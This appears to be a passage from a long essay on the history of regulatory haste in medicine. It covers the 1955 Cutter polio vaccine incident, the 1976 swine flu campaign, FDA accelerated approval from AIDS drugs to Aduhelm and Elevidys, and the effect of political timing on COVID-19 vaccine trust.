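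Scott Bokemper and colleagues at Yale came closer to a direct test in *Timing of COVID-19 vaccine approval and endorsement by public figures* (2021). They asked a nationally representative sample of voting-age Americans about a vaccine approved on one of three dates: a week before the 2020 election, a week after it, or 15 December. Cummings (2020) reported in *Politics affect public buy-in on COVID-19 vaccine, study shows* that approval a week before the election cut willingness to be vaccinated by 4.2 points, or 14 per cent, compared with approval a week after. Among Democrats, willingness fell by 8.2 points, or 25 per cent. Respondents also thought the earlier vaccine was less safe and less effective.

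An earlier date could also suggest hastier science, but that probably explains only part of the difference. Moving the date five weeks later, from 10 November to 15 December, raised willingness by only 1.7 points, less than half the increase over the two weeks that spanned the election.

Distrust also depended on who endorsed the vaccine. According to *Endorsements vs. information*, a Trump endorsement in October 2020 reduced intentions to vaccinate by about 9 points, while one from Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, raised them by 5.5. When people saw both endorsements, Fauci's cancelled out the negative effect of Trump's. In the Yale experiments, Trump's support raised confidence among Republicans about as much as Fauci's did, but sharply lowered it among Democrats.

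Critics of the political pressure may have spread some of the distrust. *The role of non–COVID-specific and COVID-specific factors in predicting a shift* recounts that prominent Democrats suggested that Trump might sacrifice safety for electoral advantage. Some of their supporters may have adopted these doubts without judging the FDA for themselves. The experiments can't separate these people from those who would have distrusted a pre-election vaccine anyway.

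These answers concern what people said they would do, and people often do something else. Kreps, Dasgupta and colleagues point to Israel, where about 75 per cent of people had said they would accept a vaccine but the first surge of vaccination stalled at around 42 per cent. They calculated that the 7-point loss from an EUA equals about 23 million Americans. If that many people were waiting only for full approval, vaccinations should have jumped when the FDA fully approved the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 23 August 2021.

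Before the FDA fully approved a COVID-19 vaccine, unvaccinated people commonly gave the lack of formal approval as a reason, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *Did FDA approval impact COVID-19 vaccine acceptance?*, but a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found no spike in first doses afterwards. Bailey and Wilson (2022), in *Vaccine Uptake in the US After Full Food and Drug Administration Approval*, compared daily vaccinations with a forecast based on the earlier American trend and on vaccinations in the United Kingdom. By 9 September, Americans had received about 1.2 million fewer first doses than forecast, a shortfall of 16 per cent, while second doses were 77 per cent above the forecast. Approval may have reassured people who had already had a first dose, but a rise in first doses a few weeks earlier could also explain the extra second doses.

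This result weakens the claim that the EUA label itself kept millions of people from getting vaccinated. It does not rule out lasting damage from the politics of 2020, because people who came to distrust the process that autumn had little reason to change their minds when the same agency granted full approval. Many of the more willing people had also had their first dose by August 2021, so those who remained were probably harder to persuade.

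Some people pay little attention to what officials decide. In a poll reported in Axios' *Changes to COVID shot guidance didn't sway public* (2025), 56 per cent of Americans had heard at least a little about new federal guidance on the COVID-19 vaccine. Of those, 63 per cent said it had no influence on whether they would get an updated dose, and 12 per cent said it had a major influence.

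## Did haste cause the harm? The polio vaccine of 1955 and the swine flu campaign of 1976

Statistics on deadlines can suggest that hurry does damage, but they rarely show how. The records of two American vaccination campaigns are detailed enough to trace the decisions step by step. In 1955 the government licensed six companies to make the first polio vaccine on the day it learned that the vaccine worked, and one company's product gave people polio. In 1976 President Gerald Ford set out to vaccinate the whole country against a flu pandemic that never came, and the vaccine paralysed some recipients.

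### How a killed vaccine could contain live virus

Jonas Salk, of the University of Pittsburgh, grew polio virus in monkey kidney cells and killed it with formaldehyde, which left it still able to provoke immunity. According to AAI's *Polio Vaccine* (2026), Salk used killed virus to simplify testing so that the vaccine could reach the public sooner. Manufacturers had to time the formaldehyde treatment precisely, because too short a treatment left live virus in the vaccine and too long a treatment made it useless.

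Vaccine manufacturers relied on a prediction about how fast the virus would die. Suppose each cubic centimetre (cc) of fluid starts with a million live particles, and formaldehyde kills nine-tenths of the survivors every 12 hours. After three days, one live particle is left per cc, and after six days, one per million cc. No practical test could find so few, so manufacturers had to trust that the virus kept dying at the same rate.

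If one particle in a billion sits inside a clump or cell debris, where formaldehyde hardly reaches it, one live particle survives in every 1,000 cc. A dose was 1 cc, so about one dose in 1,000 would contain live virus. The lots released in April 1955 averaged about 260,000 cc, so an average lot would contain about 260 live particles. A safety test on 100 cc would miss them about nine times in ten.

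The process also departed from the prediction in practice. The Public Health Service, the federal agency that controlled vaccines at the time, acknowledged in its *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) that companies had often found live virus after the date when none should have remained.

### From the field trial to the licence

The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, a charity, sponsored a large field trial of the vaccine in 1954. The manufacturer, Salk's laboratory, and the government's Laboratory of Biologics Control each had to test every lot before it was used. In March, two of the first six lots failed the government's tests, and two more failed the manufacturers' tests. The charity's advisers postponed the trial for four weeks while Salk injected about 7,500 children with commercially made vaccine, and let it begin only after all the results were clear.

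Also in 1954, Bernice Eddy, a scientist at the government laboratory, found that samples of vaccine from Cutter Laboratories, a family firm in California, paralysed some of the monkeys she injected. She reported the result, but her superiors licensed Cutter the following spring. The official calendar of events lists the failed lots of March 1954 but not Eddy's result.

To reduce variation, the trial used vaccine from only the two largest producers, Parke Davis and Eli Lilly, so its good results showed little about whether Cutter could make the vaccine safely. After the trial, the companies also removed a preservative that had weakened the vaccine. The government asked for more data and received results from 6,000 children, which indicated that the new version was safe and potent.

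On 12 April 1955 Thomas Francis, who had analysed the trial, announced in Ann Arbor, Michigan, that the polio vaccine worked. The government issued its first official manufacturing requirements that day. A group of consultants unanimously recommended licensing, and the health secretary licensed six companies to make the vaccine. That day and the next, the government's laboratory released 13 lots, four of them made by Cutter.

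The Laboratory of Biologics Control could approve the polio vaccine so quickly because companies had been sending it samples and records since January. But it no longer required three laboratories to test each lot. It released most lots after reading the manufacturer's record of production and testing, the usual practice for established vaccines. Before release, it had finished its own cell-culture tests for live virus on about half the lots and its monkey tests on six.

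### Recall and restart

On 25 April the Public Health Service heard of a Chicago child who had become paralysed about a week after a Cutter injection. Five more cases came in from California the next day. On 27 April the Surgeon General, who headed the service, asked Cutter to recall its vaccine, and the company notified its distributors in less than an hour.

Outside advisers at first supported continuing with the other companies' vaccines. But on 7 May, after hearing more about how the companies made them, the Surgeon General recommended stopping all polio vaccination. Inspectors then visited the factories. The government cleared Parke Davis vaccine again on 13 May and announced stricter requirements for every manufacturer on 27 May.

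Alexander Langmuir and Neal Nathanson, of the Communicable Disease Center (now the CDC), led the investigation. *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955*, by Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, reports that the investigators had accepted 204 cases linked to Cutter vaccine by late October. A later CDC count, in *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare*, was 260.

| Who fell ill | Cases by October 1955 | Of these, paralysed | Of these, died | Cases in the later count |
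|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated people | 79 | 61 | 5 | 94 |
| Their families | 105 | 80 | 4 | 126 |
| Others in the community | 20 | 17 | 2 | 40 |
| Total | 204 | 158 | 11 | 260 |

More relatives than vaccinated people fell ill, because a child who felt well could still pass on the virus. Two lots used in Idaho accounted for 67 cases, or 152 per 100,000 injections, while no other lot used in school clinics exceeded 15.

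The evidence against the vaccine was strong. The Public Health Service counted 35 cases among vaccinated schoolchildren, where it would have expected about five. Paralysis began in the injected limb in 43 of 55 cases with complete records, as it did in most monkeys that scientists had injected with live virus. Among people who had received Lilly's vaccine, paralysis began there in one case out of ten.

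Published totals differ partly because the investigators stopped counting at different dates. The October figures left out vaccinated people who fell ill after May and relatives who fell ill after mid-June, and Langmuir and his colleagues warned that the figures weren't final. Some writers also count only paralysed people, or only vaccinated ones. Parascandola's *The Public Health Service and the Control of Biologics*, for example, gives 71 paralytic cases and 11 deaths.

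The very large totals are estimates of infections or mild cases. DocsTeach, a teaching site that uses National Archives records, estimates that the vaccine infected 200,000 people, and *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the number of children with mild polio at 70,000. Most polio infections cause little or no illness, so investigators could not have reached these figures by counting patients. Estimates of deaths vary much less, at 10 or 11.

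### Why it happened

Salk's theory of inactivation did not hold for any company, yet only Cutter's vaccine clearly caused an outbreak. According to TIME (1955), the government's August report concluded that six Cutter lots contained enough live virus to infect people, but could not establish exactly why. The report ruled out later contamination, leaving inadequate inactivation as the explanation, and blamed "fundamental weaknesses" in the government's own safety tests for the failure to detect the live virus. The Surgeon General said there was no evidence that Cutter had deliberately cut corners. Treanor (2006), reviewing Paul Offit's book *The Cutter Incident*, also describes several causes acting together, including a process that the manufacturers did not fully understand.

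The laboratory had too few people to test everything, but more staff would not have been enough. The rule it followed let it release vaccine based on paperwork that covered only the lots a company wanted to sell. A company could discard several lots because they still contained live virus and submit the record of the next one, which had passed. The government would then have had no way of knowing how unreliable the process was.

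Dropping the triple tests removed a check that had worked, since the government's laboratory had rejected two of the first six trial lots. Those tests might have stopped some of the Cutter lots, but testing had limits. *The Wyeth Problem* (Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, 1955) examined polio cases among people linked to certain lots from another company, Wyeth. Several laboratories tested one suspect lot extensively and never found live virus. If that lot did cause the cases, even much better testing would have missed the fault.

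Haste contributed to the accident, but the records contain no sign that a politician ordered the rush. The pressure came from fear of the summer polio season and from the charity, which had ordered up to 27 million cc of vaccine in August 1954 to keep the companies producing. TIME accused the charity of rushing the programme. The Public Health Service had planned for months to license the vaccine quickly, and later conceded that the "unprecedented rapidity" of its progress had created problems of control. Because the Service was reporting on its own conduct, it had some reason to blame the novelty of the science. Moir (2020), in *To Boldly Remember Where We Have Already Been*, also blamed haste when comparing the accident with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines.

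Postponing the licence would not have helped by itself, because Cutter's lots would have been just as dangerous in June if the government had judged them by the same paperwork. The government needed the records of the failed lots, which the companies supplied at a meeting on 5 and 6 May. Officials and companies agreed on stricter tests within another three weeks. If officials had asked for those records in January, when the first samples arrived, they might have found the weakness without delaying the licence. Starting in April would have delayed it by about six weeks.

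That delay would also have done harm. In upstate New York, between late May and October 1955, paralytic polio struck 5.0 per 100,000 children aged six to ten who had received one dose that year, and 20.9 per 100,000 unvaccinated children. If those rates held nationally, one dose for each of the nearly five million people who received the other companies' vaccines prevented about 800 cases of paralysis, five times the number linked to Cutter by October. This estimate is rough because the children were not randomly assigned to vaccination. A six-week wait would have lost only part of the benefit, because most polio came later in the summer.

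The accident itself delayed vaccination more than that. TIME reported that only 6.5 million of a planned 20 million children had been vaccinated by late August.

The agency mostly kept to its written standard in 1955, but the standard was bad. The agency had copied its release rule from vaccines with long records and applied it to the polio vaccine, which companies had only just learned to make.

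### New rules and a verdict

The Public Health Service made the polio vaccine requirements mandatory; until then they had been only guides. Companies had to test larger samples at two critical points in production, and government laboratories received samples of every batch. Scientists from the service began working inside the factories. In June the service moved vaccine control from a research institute to a new Division of Biologics Standards, with more staff and its own facilities.

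These measures slowed supply. Between 26 May and 8 July the government released only about 1.8 million cc, compared with 10.5 million in the 15 days after licensing. But among people vaccinated after the reforms, Langmuir and colleagues found no lot linked to more than one case of paralysis that began in the injected limb. According to Parascandola, polio in the United States fell by 87 per cent in the vaccine's first few years.

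The courts also changed vaccine-making. According to *The Cutter Incident*, an online history with the same title as Offit's book, a court ordered Cutter to compensate victims although it had not found the company negligent. A manufacturer could now follow the government's rules, take reasonable care, and still have to pay. Many more lawsuits followed. In 1974 a federal appeals court upheld a $200,000 award against Wyeth to a baby who had caught polio after taking a live vaccine, a different type from Cutter's. Wyeth had put a printed warning in the carton, but the court held that the company had not adequately warned the patient.

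### Swine flu, 1976

In January 1976 flu spread among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. The CDC identified the virus in some of them as swine flu, related to the strain blamed for about 500,000 American deaths in 1918 and 1919. Swine flu killed one recruit, made about a dozen others ill and probably infected up to 500. Health officials found no spread between people anywhere else.

Most of what follows comes from *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), an official review that the health secretary later commissioned. Scientists advising the CDC in March privately put the chance of a pandemic at 2 to 20 per cent, but did not tell each other their figures. David Sencer, the CDC's director, then wrote a memo describing the situation as "go or no go" and recommending vaccination for everybody. One adviser, Russell Alexander, had asked what evidence would justify making the vaccine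 but storing it, and got no answer.

In 1976, health officials put pressure on the politicians. One of Ford's aides said the memo would leak if the president refused, and called it "a gun to our head". Ford consulted a group of experts that included Salk, heard no objections, and on 24 March asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child". He was fighting for his party's nomination at the time, but Neustadt and Fineberg found that party politics did not drive his decision. Some aides had told him that he could only lose politically.

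Because of the verdicts against vaccine-makers, insurers would not cover the manufacturers, who refused to bottle the vaccine without insurance. Congress hesitated until an outbreak of pneumonia at an American Legion convention in Philadelphia briefly looked like swine flu. On 12 August Ford signed a law that made the federal government the defendant in any claim and let it recover money from others at fault. By then trials had shown that single doses worked poorly in children, so the campaign began on 1 October with adults only.

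In November a doctor misunderstood a training tape and came to believe that flu vaccine could cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal nerve disease that causes paralysis. When a recently vaccinated patient developed the disease, the doctor reported it, according to *In the Age of Bioterrorism, an Affair to Remember* (2001). Further reports followed, and officials suspended the campaign on 16 December, after vaccinating about 45 million people against a pandemic that never came. The CDC later put the risk at roughly one extra case per 100,000 vaccinations, which implies about 450 cases.

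### Testing longer or waiting longer

More testing would almost certainly not have revealed such a rare harm. Even a trial of 100,000 volunteers would probably have produced only one or two extra cases, which doctors could easily have put down to chance. Detecting the harm took mass vaccination and the CDC's new system for monitoring side effects.

Storing the vaccine until swine flu reappeared would have prevented every case of Guillain-Barré syndrome linked to it. Neustadt and Fineberg think officials should have decided to manufacture the vaccine in March, when the companies needed to order eggs to grow it in, and decided separately whether to use it. Sencer argued that air travel would spread the virus faster than clinics could vaccinate people. CDC staff expected mass vaccination to take two or three months, and immunity took another two weeks to develop. Some sceptical state officials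 thought they could finish vaccinating in six weeks to two months.

A rough calculation suggests that Sencer's position was more reasonable than its reputation. Suppose a pandemic would have killed 50,000 Americans, a tenth of the toll of 1918, and vaccination would have prevented all the deaths. At a 2 per cent chance of a pandemic, the lowest of the advisers' estimates, vaccinating 200 million people would have saved 1,000 lives on average. It would also have caused about 2,000 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, and 100 deaths if one in 20 of those patients died. On these assumptions, vaccinating everybody in advance was better than doing nothing. It was also better than storing the vaccine, unless a late start could still have saved nine-tenths of the lives.

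But by July most specialists thought a pandemic less likely, since no new cases had appeared. If the chance had fallen to one in 1,000 by October, vaccination would have saved only 50 lives on average and caused 100 deaths. Officials did not yet know about these deaths, but they could have noticed that the benefit was shrinking. When Ford asked in July whether anything had changed, Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, replied that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. Neustadt and Fineberg pointed out that calling the probability unknown left no way to show that it had fallen.

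Officials also had reasons not to reopen the question. In 1976 they feared blame for delay more than blame for acting, although economists who study drug approval think officials generally fear the reverse. If a pandemic had come while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator, everyone would have known whom to blame. In June, state officials objected that their plans had gone too far to change. The dispute over insurance then delayed the first injections from July to October, which probably spared some people from Guillain-Barré syndrome.

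## Was weaker evidence a good bargain? AIDS drugs and accelerated approval

The swine flu campaign prepared for an epidemic that never arrived, but AIDS was already killing nearly everyone who developed it. AIDS patients organised well enough to publicly blame the FDA for delay, which officials are not usually blamed for. Between 1987 and 1992 the agency approved three AIDS drugs, each on weaker evidence than the last. It also wrote a rule, accelerated approval, that let it approve drugs for other diseases on weaker evidence.

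### AZT: a short trial with a clear answer

AZT was a failed cancer drug from 1964. In the mid-1980s government scientists found that it acted against HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, and patients first took it in June 1985, according to *Fast Track* (Messner, 2008), a history of the FDA's faster routes to approval. In February 1986 its maker, Burroughs Wellcome, began a placebo-controlled trial in 282 people with AIDS or a less advanced form of the disease. Time's *A Ray of Hope in the Fight Against Aids* reported that the trial was due to run until December, but the organisers stopped it on 20 September.

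*The efficacy of azidothymidine (AZT) in the treatment of patients with AIDS* (1987) reports 19 deaths among the 137 patients on placebo and one among the 145 on AZT. If AZT had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in 100,000 trials.

Only 27 patients had finished the trial's planned 24 weeks, so nobody knew how long the benefit lasted. It was also unclear whether the drug would help people who were less ill. *The toxicity of azidothymidine (AZT) in the treatment of patients with AIDS* (1987) reported that the drug suppressed patients' bone marrow. The FDA's advisers discussed these gaps in the evidence in January 1987 and backed approval, on the understanding that the company would then study less ill patients. The agency approved AZT in March. By then about 4,000 people were already taking it under a programme for seriously ill patients.

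The FDA approved AZT without a second trial or long follow-up, but it still had a randomised trial that counted deaths. It had occasionally accepted a single trial before when a drug clearly prolonged life, so AZT is a poor example of an agency lowering its standard.

### The protest of October 1988

ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, demonstrated outside the FDA's headquarters on 11 October 1988. Yandell recounts in *Picking Up the Pace* that the protesters wanted the agency to abandon placebo groups in AIDS trials and to release promising drugs much sooner. A week later, the FDA announced that it would consider approving drugs for life-threatening illnesses based on the results of phase 2 trials.

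A federal rule takes longer than a week to write, and Messner traces this one to a request from Vice President George H. W. Bush, who chaired a task force on reducing regulation. She finds that the FDA modelled it on the handling of AZT and on proposals from the 1970s. The protest may have affected the rule's timing, but it can't have supplied much of its content. The agency also resisted pressure to relax its evidence standard, and still expected two independent trials in most cases. The protesters wanted to abolish placebo groups, but comparison with a placebo group had established AZT's value in seven months.

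ACT UP had unlikely allies in drug companies and conservatives, who had complained for a decade that the FDA was too slow. Their case now had the support of dying patients, many of them gay men whom the Reagan administration had largely ignored.

### ddI: approval on a blood count

AZT soon disappointed because many patients could not tolerate it and the virus became resistant to it. In 1989 the FDA let Bristol-Myers give a related drug, ddI, to patients outside its trials based on phase 1 results alone. Mark Harrington, an AIDS activist who later sat with the FDA's advisers, gives estimates of how many people took ddI before approval that range from 16,000 (Harrington 1996) to more than 35,000 (*Before the Discovery of HAART*).

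Early access made trials harder to run. Roche wanted 320 volunteers to compare another drug, ddC, with AZT, but recruited only 111 and blamed the free supply of ddI. With so few patients, the risk of death on AZT could have been anywhere from half to four times the risk on ddC.

When Bristol-Myers applied for approval of ddI in July 1991, it submitted a mix of 12 studies, none of which had randomly assigned patients to ddI or another treatment over the same period. The FDA therefore asked for early results from a government-funded trial that was still running. Researchers had randomly assigned patients already taking AZT to stay on it or switch to ddI. After eight weeks, according to Harrington, the patients who switched had gained about 15 CD4 cells (the immune cells that HIV destroys) per cubic millimetre of blood, while the others had kept losing them.

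The advisers saw data on cell counts but not on illnesses and deaths, because their meetings were public and the agency feared that bad interim news about patients' health would lead volunteers to leave the trial. A divided committee recommended approval. David Kessler, the FDA's new commissioner, attended both days. He belonged to a working group that favoured approval on surrogate endpoints and reported to Vice President Dan Quayle's council on deregulation. Kessler later told Congress that the FDA had acted as a "proponent of the drug".

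The agency approved ddI in October 1991. Its letter required the company to submit confirmatory results and warned that the agency would expect the company to withdraw the drug immediately if they were bad. The results arrived within six months because the trial was already under way. Patients who switched to ddI did modestly better than those who stayed on AZT.

### The rule of 1992, and ddC

The FDA published its proposed rule on accelerated approval on 15 April 1992, five days before its advisers met to consider ddC. Kessler told them that the rule was modeled on their decision on ddI. It turned that decision into a general policy that let a company win approval on a surrogate endpoint if it then ran a confirmatory trial.

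Paul Leber, an FDA official, thought the proposed rule seemed inconsistent with the legal requirement for substantial evidence, and suggested that such a change might be one for Congress to make. A group led by Louis Lasagna, who had chaired a review calling for faster approvals, argued that the FDA had no power to make approval depend on later trials. Biotechnology companies wanted the agency to accept results that chance would produce 15 or 20 per cent of the time, instead of the customary 5 per cent, but the agency refused. The FDA issued the final rule in December 1992 without substantive changes.

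The FDA changed this standard openly, publishing the text, taking comments and replying to critics. But it had already made the exception that the rule described. In 1991 one of its lawyers told the advisers that the 1988 rules called for the "broadest flexibility" in judging ddI, although the company had not followed particular steps set out in those rules. Approving ddI therefore bent the existing standard. Messner argues that the FDA often makes exceptions in hard cases and writes the rule afterwards. It had approved some cancer drugs because they shrank tumours, for example, long before it had a written policy on surrogate endpoints.

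The new rule's first test went badly. In a trial of 635 patients, those who took ddC alone were almost twice as likely to die as those on AZT. The advisers refused to back ddC alone but voted nine to three for combining it with AZT. The evidence for the combination was a rise in CD4 counts in a trial with about nine patients per group, plus early results from another company's study. Harrington voted yes because patients badly needed new treatments, even though the drug didn't look effective.

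The FDA approved the combination of AZT and ddC in June 1992, before the accelerated approval rule was final. In 1993 another trial found that, in people who had already taken AZT, the combination was about 50 per cent more toxic than either drug alone and no more effective. Harrington says Roche never carried out the follow-up studies it had promised.

### How a surrogate endpoint fails

A surrogate endpoint saves time because it changes sooner than a patient's health. It is a good guide only if it measures something through which the drug helps the patient, and if the drug does little harm in other ways. It isn't enough that sick people have abnormal readings. In its 1992 proposal the FDA gave the example of pneumonia, which causes fever, although lowering the fever does not cure the infection.

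Heart specialists had recently learned how badly a plausible surrogate can mislead. People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors gave them flecainide or encainide, which suppressed the irregular beats. A trial that began in 1987 found that the drugs increased deaths.

CD4 counts looked more promising. HIV destroys CD4 cells, and people with few of them tend to die sooner, so a drug that raises the count ought to help. But the count could predict who would die without a drug's effect on the count predicting whether that drug would save them. Researchers in Britain, Ireland and France tested this on a large scale by randomly assigning 1,749 people who had HIV but no symptoms either to take AZT at once or to wait until they became ill or their counts stayed low. The Concorde Coordinating Committee, in *Concorde*, reported these results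 in 1994:

| | AZT at once | AZT deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Median change in CD4 count after three months | +20 | −9 |
| Estimated survival after three years | 92% | 94% |
| AIDS or death within three years | 18% | 18% |
| Haemoglobin below 10 g/dL, a sign of anaemia, within three years | 8% | 2% |

The difference of 29 cells was far too large to be due to chance, and it lasted for up to three years. Based on the counts, starting AZT early looked better, but people who did so lived no longer and had more side effects. Concorde shows that starting early brought no lasting gain, but not that AZT was useless, because 418 of the 872 people who waited took it at some point. A likely reason for the result is that AZT taken alone stopped working as the virus became resistant, so it no longer helped patients who had started early by the time they fell ill.

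Spencer Cox, another activist, cited a broader comparison by the statistician Thomas Fleming, in which CD4 counts in HIV drug trials had moved in the same direction as patients' health about 51 per cent of the time, no better than chance (Cox, 1995). The figure probably overstates the problem, because when two weak drugs are about equally good, luck decides which group does slightly better, and no blood test could predict that. Surrogates are more informative when a drug has a large effect. Drug companies, insurers and patient groups interviewed for *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) named a large effect on the surrogate as a good sign that a drug would later win full approval.

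### The activists divide

Harrington, Cox and other former members of ACT UP had formed the Treatment Action Group (TAG), and after the Concorde trial they concluded that early access had deprived patients of answers about the drugs. Harrington thought in hindsight that a much larger ddI trial would have given an answer in six months instead of three years and made mass distribution of the drug unnecessary.

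Cox complained that if small studies of blood counts produce good results and large studies of deaths produce bad ones, a company that can win approval with the small studies has a financial reason to avoid the large ones. Cox called this a "mandate for ignorance".

In 1994 Roche prepared to seek accelerated approval for saquinavir, the first protease inhibitor, a class of drug that attacked HIV in a new way. Fewer than 300 patients had taken it in the main trial, for less than six months. On 16 June TAG and three other AIDS organisations wrote to Kessler opposing the application. They argued that approval on so little evidence would set a low standard for every later drug in the class, and they also cited Roche's conduct over ddC.

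Other activists were furious, and TAG became, in Harrington's words, "the most unpopular AIDS organization in the country". Its critics had a serious case, since AIDS deaths were still rising and saquinavir turned out to help. The disease killed 50,798 Americans in 1995. The FDA gave saquinavir accelerated approval late that year, and in May 1996 Roche reported that it prolonged the lives of patients with advanced disease who took it with an older drug.

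But early approval could have done more harm with saquinavir than with ddI. The dose was much too low, and Harrington says only about 4 per cent of the drug reached the blood. That was enough for the virus to become resistant to saquinavir and to the stronger protease inhibitors that were about to follow. A patient who took saquinavir early might have lost the benefit of a better drug a year later.

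After TAG's campaign, Roche doubled one of its main trials from 1,500 patients to 3,000. Abbott adopted a design proposed by Cox, in which patients took whichever older drugs they chose and researchers randomly added either Abbott's protease inhibitor, ritonavir, or a placebo. In February 1996 Abbott reported that ritonavir had halved the risk of death over six months, and the FDA quickly gave it full approval. In BioSpace's *FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway Drives Momentum for Intractable, Fatal Diseases*, the drug company executive Emil Kakkis defends the use of blood tests because "too many people would have to get sick and die" in trials that waited for clinical results. This is a strong argument when a drug works slowly or modestly. In advanced AIDS, a trial of a powerful drug needed only six months to show that it saved lives, though patients on placebo did die in those months.

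Giving patients early access to a drug could sometimes produce evidence too. When Bristol-Myers gave its drug d4T to 27,000 patients before approval, it compared two doses and learned that the lower one was safer. A trial within an access programme can't easily show whether a drug works better than no drug, but it can answer practical questions that a small trial would leave unanswered.

Patient groups still cite ACT UP when they lobby for looser rules. In The Nation's *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP*, a former member who has lived on HIV drugs since 1996 objects that these groups remember only the campaign for speed. The member agrees that the FDA of the 1980s was slow and conservative, but says the larger problem was that the drugs didn't work well. Activists soon came to demand "Access AND answers", according to the article. They wanted companies to give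 unproven drugs away while trials continued, because "marketing approval is the only carrot the FDA has" to get those trials finished. The article opposes the Promising Pathways Act, a bill that would let companies sell drugs on even less evidence than accelerated approval requires and take up to eight years to supply the remaining evidence.

### The record to 2026

Most accelerated approvals since 1992 have gone to cancer drugs. Two recent analyses, Ronnebaum's *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* and Friends of Cancer Research's *30 Years of Accelerated Approval*, count each approved use of a drug separately and report broadly similar outcomes after approval. Ronnebaum's analysis covers 1992 to 2025 but excludes vaccines, blood products and gene therapies.

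| Outcome | Ronnebaum | Friends of Cancer Research (344 approvals) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit confirmed, full approval | 60% | 189 (55%) |
| Confirmation still pending | 26% | 110 (32%) |
| Withdrawn | 14% | 45 (13%) |

About four in five of the settled cases led to full approval. Ronnebaum found that 8 per cent of all accelerated approvals ended because the drug showed no benefit, 3 per cent because nobody ran the trial, and 2 per cent for safety reasons.

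Full approval doesn't prove that a drug was good. BioSpace counts every early HIV drug as a success, including ddC, which won full approval in 1996. A few strong drugs also account for many of the successes. By February 2024, 14 of the cancer drug Keytruda's 18 accelerated approvals had been converted to full approval, according to Clinical Leader (2026).

Faster approval usually brings each patient a real but modest gain. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs gave 911,000 patients an extra 263,000 years of life by 2022, an average of about three and a half months each.

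Confirmatory trials have often run late. In 2022 the health department's inspector general found that, of 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials, 35 had trials past their original completion dates. Ronnebaum reports that the median wait for full approval fell from 46 months for 1992–2014 to 34 months for 2015–2025. The actual drop may be smaller, because recent drugs with slow trials are not yet counted.

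### Aduhelm and Elevidys

In November 2020 the FDA's advisers considered Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, which clears amyloid plaque from the brain. Billy Dunn, who ran the agency's neuroscience office, told them the agency would not use amyloid as a surrogate for effectiveness, and the committee voted almost unanimously against the drug. In June 2021 the FDA gave Aduhelm accelerated approval, using amyloid as the surrogate. Three advisers resigned. Congressional investigators later raised the possibility that the agency had used accelerated approval to get around clinical evidence too weak for full approval.

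The FDA clearly bent its process. It told its advisers what evidence it would consider and changed its mind after they had voted, so they never judged the drug on the basis the agency used to approve it. That flawed procedure doesn't prove that amyloid was the wrong surrogate, though. Leqembi, another drug that clears amyloid, received accelerated approval in January 2023 and full approval that July, after a trial that measured patients' decline. Critics still question how much it helps. Biogen discontinued Aduhelm in 2024.

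Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease in children, had a more basic problem. It makes muscles produce a shortened version of a protein that patients lack, and its maker, Sarepta, offered the amount of this shortened protein as the surrogate. FDA reviewers objected that this measured whether the treatment had reached the muscle, not whether the protein did anything useful. The advisers narrowly backed approval, which the agency granted in June 2023. Four months later Elevidys missed the main goal of its confirmatory trial. In 2024 Peter Marks, who headed the FDA's vaccine and biologics centre, overruled staff reviewers and gave it full approval for patients who could still walk. Several children have since died after treatment.

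Sarepta had won a similar argument in 2016. The FDA approved its earlier Duchenne drug, Exondys 51, although the agency's advisers had voted seven to three, with three abstentions, that the company lacked substantial evidence that the drug worked. One case can't prove that the first exception caused the second, but Sarepta had good reason to try a protein measurement again.

### Making companies finish the trials

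The histories of ddI and ddC suggest that the 1992 bargain was only partly enforceable. Confirmatory trials of both drugs were already running when the FDA approved them, and results arrived within about a year. They were good for ddI but bad for ddC. The agency left ddC on sale anyway, and by Harrington's account Roche never carried out the further studies it had promised. Once a drug is on the market, volunteers are harder to find and the company has less reason to pay for a trial that might end sales of its product.

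The FDA's power to withdraw drugs has been a weak safeguard. Ronnebaum found that manufacturers themselves requested 92 per cent of withdrawals, which could mean that the threat works or that the agency waits until companies agree. RAPS's *Accelerated Approval in Oncology* reports an older FDA count of five withdrawn cancer uses. Companies voluntarily gave up four of them after their trials failed, and the FDA withdrew the fifth, Roche's Avastin for breast cancer, in 2011.

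The 2022 law therefore put more weight on what happens before approval, when the FDA has most power over the company. It let the agency require that the confirmatory trial already be under way, and made companies report progress every 180 days instead of once a year. Under later guidance, a trial counts as under way only if it has a realistic completion date, has begun enrolling patients and shows signs of finishing on time, though the FDA can make exceptions. For cancer drugs, the agency now prefers randomised trials. Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* reports FDA data in which cancer drugs reached full approval nearly two years sooner when the trial had already started. Companies with promising drugs may start their trials earlier, so the law may not speed up other drugs by as much.

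The arguments over Aduhelm and Elevidys concerned the choice of surrogate, so earlier trials would not have settled them. The law still leaves the FDA to judge which surrogates are "reasonably likely" to predict benefit. Sasinowski and Varond (2016), in *FDA's Flexibility in Subpart H Approvals*, examined 19 accelerated approvals for diseases other than AIDS and cancer and found that the strength of the evidence varied widely. A drug could be weak on any one of the factors in the FDA's guidance and still win approval. The two lawyers welcomed this flexibility and wanted the agency to use the pathway more. But the flexibility also gives companies and patient groups more room to press for approval, and makes it hard for outsiders to tell when the agency has yielded to pressure.

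## Can review be faster without asking for less evidence? Vaccine authorization in 2020

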